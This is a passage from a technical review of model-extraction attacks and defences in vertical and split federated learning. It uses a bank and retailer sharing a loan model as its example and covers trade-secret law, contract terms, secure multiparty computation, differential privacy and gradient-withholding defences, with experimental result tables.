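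A duty to limit use changes the legal position in both the EU and the US. In the EU, using a trade secret without the holder's consent is unlawful if it breaches "a contractual or any other duty" to limit its use. US law covers use without consent by someone who knew they had acquired the secret in circumstances that created such a duty. On this wording, a retailer that had agreed to use the gradients only for the joint model couldn't justify using them to build a private credit model simply by pointing out that the bank had sent them. Its defence would be much stronger without such a duty. EU courts can order an infringer to stop using a secret and to destroy files that contain it.

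It is less clear whose secret a bottom model is. The EU directive defines the holder of a trade secret as whoever lawfully controls it. The retailer controls its bottom model, but the bank's labels shaped its weights.

### What the contract has to settle

WIPO's *Trade secrets in collaborative innovation* distinguishes background intellectual property, which each partner brings, from foreground property, which the collaboration produces. The labels and purchase histories are background. The trained weights are presumably foreground, though the bank might argue that the retailer's bottom model also contains the bank's background knowledge. WIPO warns that a partner can give up control of what it brought by agreeing to joint ownership. One company could instead own the result and license the other to use it.

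For the bank and the retailer, the contract would have to specify at least:

- who owns each bottom model, the top model and any later versions;
- whether embeddings, gradients and predictions are confidential, and for how long;
- which uses each side may make of them, including whether the retailer may attach its own output layer or the bank may train a replacement for the retailer's model;
- whether either side may add watermarks or use defences such as DIMIP without telling the other;
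- what each side must delete when the partnership ends, including saved model versions and stored messages.

WIPO also suggests periodic audits, which seem especially important here because a breach would be hard to prove from outside. A retailer with its own store-card records could, without copying, build a model that makes the same predictions as the bank's for most customers, and both EU and US law allow independent discovery. To distinguish independent work from copying, the bank would need to see which data and starting weights the retailer had used, so the contract should require both companies to keep records of them.

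## Which defences reduce what can be copied, and at what cost?

A bank and a retailer that want to limit copying can hide the messages they exchange during training, or limit how much the results of training reveal. Cryptography hides the messages well, but the retailer can still build a copy if it ends up with a useful bottom model or sees which customers the bank approves.

### Computing on secret shares

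*Secure multiparty computation* (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing them to each other. Many protocols split every number into random shares. Suppose one value in an embedding is 7, and arithmetic wraps round at 100, so that 107 becomes 7. The retailer could split the value into 23, 51 and 33, which add up to 107. Someone who sees only two of these shares learns nothing about the value, because the third could bring the total to any number.

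Servers can add two secret numbers by adding their shares, but multiplication takes more work. If $x = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $y = y_1 + y_2 + y_3$, the product has nine terms. In a common three-server scheme, each server holds two of the three shares of every number. The server with shares 1 and 2 can calculate $x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1$, and the other two servers calculate the remaining six terms. The servers then have to exchange masked results before the next step. A neural network needs so many multiplications that this traffic makes secure training slow.

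If the companies send only secret shares of their embeddings and labels, and the servers also keep the top model in secret shares, the bank doesn't get the embeddings it would need to train a copy of the retailer's bottom model. The retailer doesn't get the gradients it would need to infer the labels.

The retailer still has to train its bottom model. If the servers send it ordinary gradients, the earlier attacks still work. If the servers train the bottom model in shares as well, the overhead grows with the size of the network. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues know of no one who has trained even ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, entirely in MPC (*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, 2026). Zhang, Wilson and Kerschbaum (2026) consider MPC too slow for larger models even if it covers only the top model, and propose a top model that is part public and part private.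 *Vertical Federated XGBoost with Privacy Preservation via Secure Multiparty Computation* (2026) applies secure computation to decision trees instead.

Hiding only some layers could be a compromise. *VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes masking layers to protect labels, with an adjustable level of privacy. A retailer that couldn't see all the weights of its bottom model couldn't simply attach an output head and use the result without the other participants.

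### What MPC leaves in view

MPC guarantees that participants learn nothing beyond their own inputs and the outputs they are supposed to receive, so an attack that needs only those outputs works just as well with MPC as without it.

*Model Extraction Attack on MPC Hardened Vertical Federated Learning* (Wang et al., 2025) addresses this problem. The VTarbel attack described earlier gives an idea of how much the outputs reveal, although researchers tested it in VFL without MPC. The passive party built an accurate surrogate from predicted labels, its own features and its own trained bottom model. It would still have all of these if MPC protected only the top model and the party could train its bottom model as usual.

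Predictions can be more useful to an attacker than gradients, so hiding gradients may not protect a split federated learning (SFL) server that still answers prediction queries. Li and colleagues tested two existing extraction attacks on SFL, using prediction queries and images from CIFAR-100. Both made very accurate copies of a CIFAR-10 model, even when the server held most of the layers. A third attack needed no real images and succeeded with two million queries when the server held five layers. The attacks that used gradients and no training data failed when the server held eight layers.

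Some attacks aim to recover a model's weights from its outputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods mostly work only on "contractive" networks, whose layers get narrower, and propose a way to relax that restriction. A retailer would presumably find such methods hard to use because it controls only part of each input.

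MPC can even give a dishonest participant new ways to extract the model. If a participant adds 5 to its share of a hidden number, the number itself rises by 5. In some secure prediction services, the customer holds shares of values from inside the network, so it can shift one of them and see whether the answer changes, which an ordinary customer can't do. *SEEK* (2022) uses such an attack to extract a model's parameters from class labels alone. The attack targets prediction services, not VFL. Protocols with *malicious security*, which protect against participants that break the rules, can prevent it.

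### Protecting the records but publishing the model

Jin and colleagues combine MPC with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single record can influence what the servers release. If datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, a training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $S$. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger protection. With $\epsilon = 1$, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With $\epsilon = 8$, the factor is nearly 3,000.

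In the simpler version of their framework, the bottom models are pre-trained and stay frozen:

1. Each company runs its bottom model once on all its records and sends shares of the embeddings to three servers. The active party also sends shares of the labels.
2. For each batch, the servers calculate every record's gradient for the top model in shares and scale down any that are too large.
3. They add the gradients together, add random noise, and update the top model.
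4. After training, they reconstruct the top model and publish it.

Another version also trains the bottom models. Each company chooses some of its layers, and the servers return one noisy gradient $\tilde{g}$ for those layers, covering the whole batch:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\,(J\hat{g} + n)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $J$ describes how the embeddings change with the chosen weights, $\hat{g}$ contains each record's scaled-down gradient, and $n$ is the noise. The company knows $J$, so it can estimate $\hat{g}$ and use the estimate to train its bottom model.

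The table shows results for two-party VFL on CIFAR-10, with bottom models pre-trained on ImageNet. The two versions with frozen bottom models differ in how they add noise. The last two columns give the servers' time and traffic for a batch of 128 images on a simulated local network.

| Version | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 1$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 8$ | Time per batch | Traffic per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
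| No protection | 90.0% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Frozen bottom models, shuffled records | 69.4% | 73.7% | 14.9 s | 474 MB |
| Frozen bottom models, correlated noise | 69.3% | 71.2% | 14.6 s | 454 MB |
| Trained bottom models, correlated noise | 69.6% | 71.5% | 132.8 s | 6,221 MB |

Training the bottom models took nine times as long as freezing them and added only 0.3 points. On 50,000 images, 20 epochs would take about 32 hours with frozen bottom models and correlated noise, and 12 days with trained ones. Jin and colleagues measured these times on a single laptop thread. Dedicated servers would probably be faster, but the times exclude some work that the servers do in advance.

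Noise explains only part of the accuracy loss. When the bottom models were pre-trained on CIFAR-100, the version with shuffled records reached 81.2% at $\epsilon = 1$ and 81.7% at $\epsilon = 10$, which allows much less noise. The unprotected system reached 91.4%. Most of that gap probably comes from freezing the bottom models, which the unprotected system trained.

Secure computation greatly reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy, because the servers add the noise to the combined gradient. At $\epsilon = 8$, accuracy after 100 epochs was 72.9% for the version with shuffled records, compared with 24.0% when each company added noise to its own embeddings instead.

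The framework doesn't protect the top model from copying, because step 4 gives it to everyone. The top model in these experiments was a single layer. If the loan model also had a single-layer top model, the retailer could rank applicants as described earlier, using the published weights instead of recovering them from gradients. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about any one borrower, but a copier wants the general relationship between purchases and default.

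The framework protects the retailer's bottom model during training, because the bank never sees its embeddings. That protection would end if the bank ran the published top model itself, since it would need the retailer's embedding for every new applicant. The servers could instead keep the top model split into shares and calculate predictions securely, but they would have to take part in every loan decision.

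Jin and colleagues tested *membership inference*, not extraction. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. The attack's AUC (random guessing scores 0.5) fell from 0.68 without protection to between 0.51 and 0.52 at $\epsilon = 8$.

Jin and colleagues' guarantees also assume that every participant follows the protocol and that an attacker observes at most one server. They argue that organisations have too much to lose from cheating, but an attacker that breaks the rules can exploit training protocols of this type with almost no risk of detection. They note that actively secure components could replace theirs.

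### Making the client's layers less useful

The defences in this section and the next come from SFL, where a client that copies the server's layers has a complete working model.

Li and colleagues discouraged large weights in the client's layers with *L1 regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the client's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many weights towards zero, so the client's layers extract less from the images and give an attacker a worse starting point.

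The test of this defence used VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, against an attacker running Train-ME with 1,000 labelled images. The last column gives the error when a curious server tries to reconstruct the clients' images, so a higher number means better protection for the clients.

| Server layers | $\lambda$ | Original model | Copy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 91.45% | 91.02% | 0.0217 |
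| 4 | 0.00005 | 90.66% | 89.44% | 0.0274 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 82.96% | 80.56% | 0.0262 |
| 5 | 0 | 91.71% | 90.23% | 0.0114 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 90.43% | 87.45% | 0.0270 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 88.37% | 82.18% | 0.0239 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 85.00% | 76.45% | 0.0145 |

With five server layers, the lightest penalty lowered the original model's score by 1.3 points and the copy's by 2.8. The strongest penalty lowered them by 6.7 and 13.8 points. With four server layers, the strongest penalty lowered the original's score almost as much as the copy's, which makes it a poor trade-off.

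Even the worst copy with five server layers was about 27 points more accurate than a network the client trained alone on 1,000 images in the main experiments, so the attacker still gained a lot from taking part.

A bank would have trouble using this defence in VFL because the retailer trains its own bottom model and could leave out the penalty. In SFL, a client that left it out would have less effect, because the server averages its layers with those of the other clients. The bank could instead put a penalty into the gradients it returns, as DIMIP does.

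### Withholding gradients from suspicious clients

In the later SFL study, Li and colleagues judged that L1 regularisation reduces accuracy too much. They proposed a defence that exploits a weakness of the EMGAN attack. EMGAN creates images that the server's model classifies easily, so the attacker's training loss is unusually low. The server therefore returns gradients only when a client's loss is above a chosen multiple of the average loss.

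The defence lowered the accuracy of EMGAN's copy to 75% for an attacker with training images and 38% for one without, down by 8 and 43 points. Li and colleagues report no harm to honest clients. (They say that the attacker with images had 1% of the training data, but an eight-point drop to 75% matches their earlier result for 0.1%, or 50 images.)

This kind of defence probably can't reduce the attacker's accuracy much below 75%. The earlier results showed that an attacker with 50 labelled images does about as well without any gradient queries, and withholding gradients still leaves the attacker with those images and its own layers of the model.

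The defence stops working when honest clients also have little data, as in a system of many phones, because their losses no longer differ clearly from the attacker's. An attacker that knew the rule might also raise its loss on purpose. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker's images have a loss of 0.1 each. If it mislabels five images in a batch of 100, each with a loss of 10, the batch average rises to about 0.6. This is above the threshold, so the attacker gets its gradients, although the wrong labels slightly damage the model it wants to copy. Li and colleagues didn't test this attack.

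The rule doesn't apply directly to VFL, where a low loss would usually mean that the joint model predicts a customer well, not that the retailer is cheating.

### Where to cut the network

The server can also protect its model by keeping more of the layers, but a shallower client model makes the clients' images easier to reconstruct.

In the L1 experiments, moving from four to five server layers without a penalty cut the error in reconstructing the clients' images by almost half, from 0.0217 to 0.0114, but lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.8 points. The clients lost a lot of privacy for very little protection of the server's model. A much larger increase makes copying harder, as the earlier results with eight server layers show, but exposes the clients' images even more.

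The EMGAN study deals with this by setting a minimum reconstruction error of 0.025 and giving clients the fewest layers that meet it. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, this left five layers on the server. But the earlier study measured an error of 0.0114 for the same split, less than half the minimum. The studies may have used different reconstruction attacks, and the earlier one gave its attacker 10,000 images from the same dataset. A cut layer that looks safe against one attack may fail against another.

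Training methods that make images harder to reconstruct could ease the conflict by allowing a shallower client model. The lightest L1 penalty did make reconstruction harder, raising the reconstruction error to 0.0270 with five server layers. Li and colleagues recommend designing data and model protection together.

In VFL, making the retailer's bottom model shallower would benefit the bank at the retailer's expense. A shallower bottom model gives the retailer a weaker predictor, as the experiments on moving the cut layer showed, and is easier for the bank to copy, as in the PCAT experiments in split learning.

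### Making a copy less useful

If the companies can't prevent copying, they can still make some later attacks harder. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a passive party trains a surrogate top model and uses it to corrupt the joint predictions. The paper's defence secretly selects a random sample of predictions and repeats the passive party's computation using a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that its owner can't tamper with. It also checks that the data and model haven't changed.

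If the other party tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions, the active party detects it with 99.99% probability. This takes about 166 checks, assuming they are independent and never miss an altered prediction. The same number of checks would catch a retailer that altered one prediction in 1,000 only about 15% of the time, so someone trying to get a few particular customers approved could easily go undetected.

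### Comparing the defences

An attacker that knows about a defence can often work around it, as VENOM did with Rake. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) lists adaptive detection and more advanced defences among the open problems. The table includes the main defences from earlier sections and uses the three extraction targets introduced there: a standalone predictor, a top-model copy and a full copy.

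| Defence | What it protects | Tested in | Cost | Tested against an adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with differential privacy | Full copy, by hiding embeddings during training; it publishes the top model | Two-party VFL, but not against extraction | About 10 to 20 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8$; slow training | No |
| Noisy or compressed gradients | Standalone predictor | Two-party VFL | Large loss of accuracy for strong protection | No |
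| DIMIP | Standalone predictor | Two-party VFL | Less than 3 points of accuracy | No |
| Rake | Full copy, by disguising embeddings | VFL with two or four passive parties | Very little on tabular data, probably more on images | Yes; VENOM overcame much of the protection |
| L1 regularisation | Top-model copy, which in SFL is also a full copy | SFL | 1.3 to 6.7 points of accuracy with five server layers | No |
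| Withholding gradients at low loss | Top-model copy, which in SFL is also a full copy | SFL | No reported harm to honest clients, but fails if they have little data | No |
| More layers on the server or active party | Top-model copy in SFL; standalone predictor in VFL | SFL and VFL | Inputs become easier to reconstruct | No |
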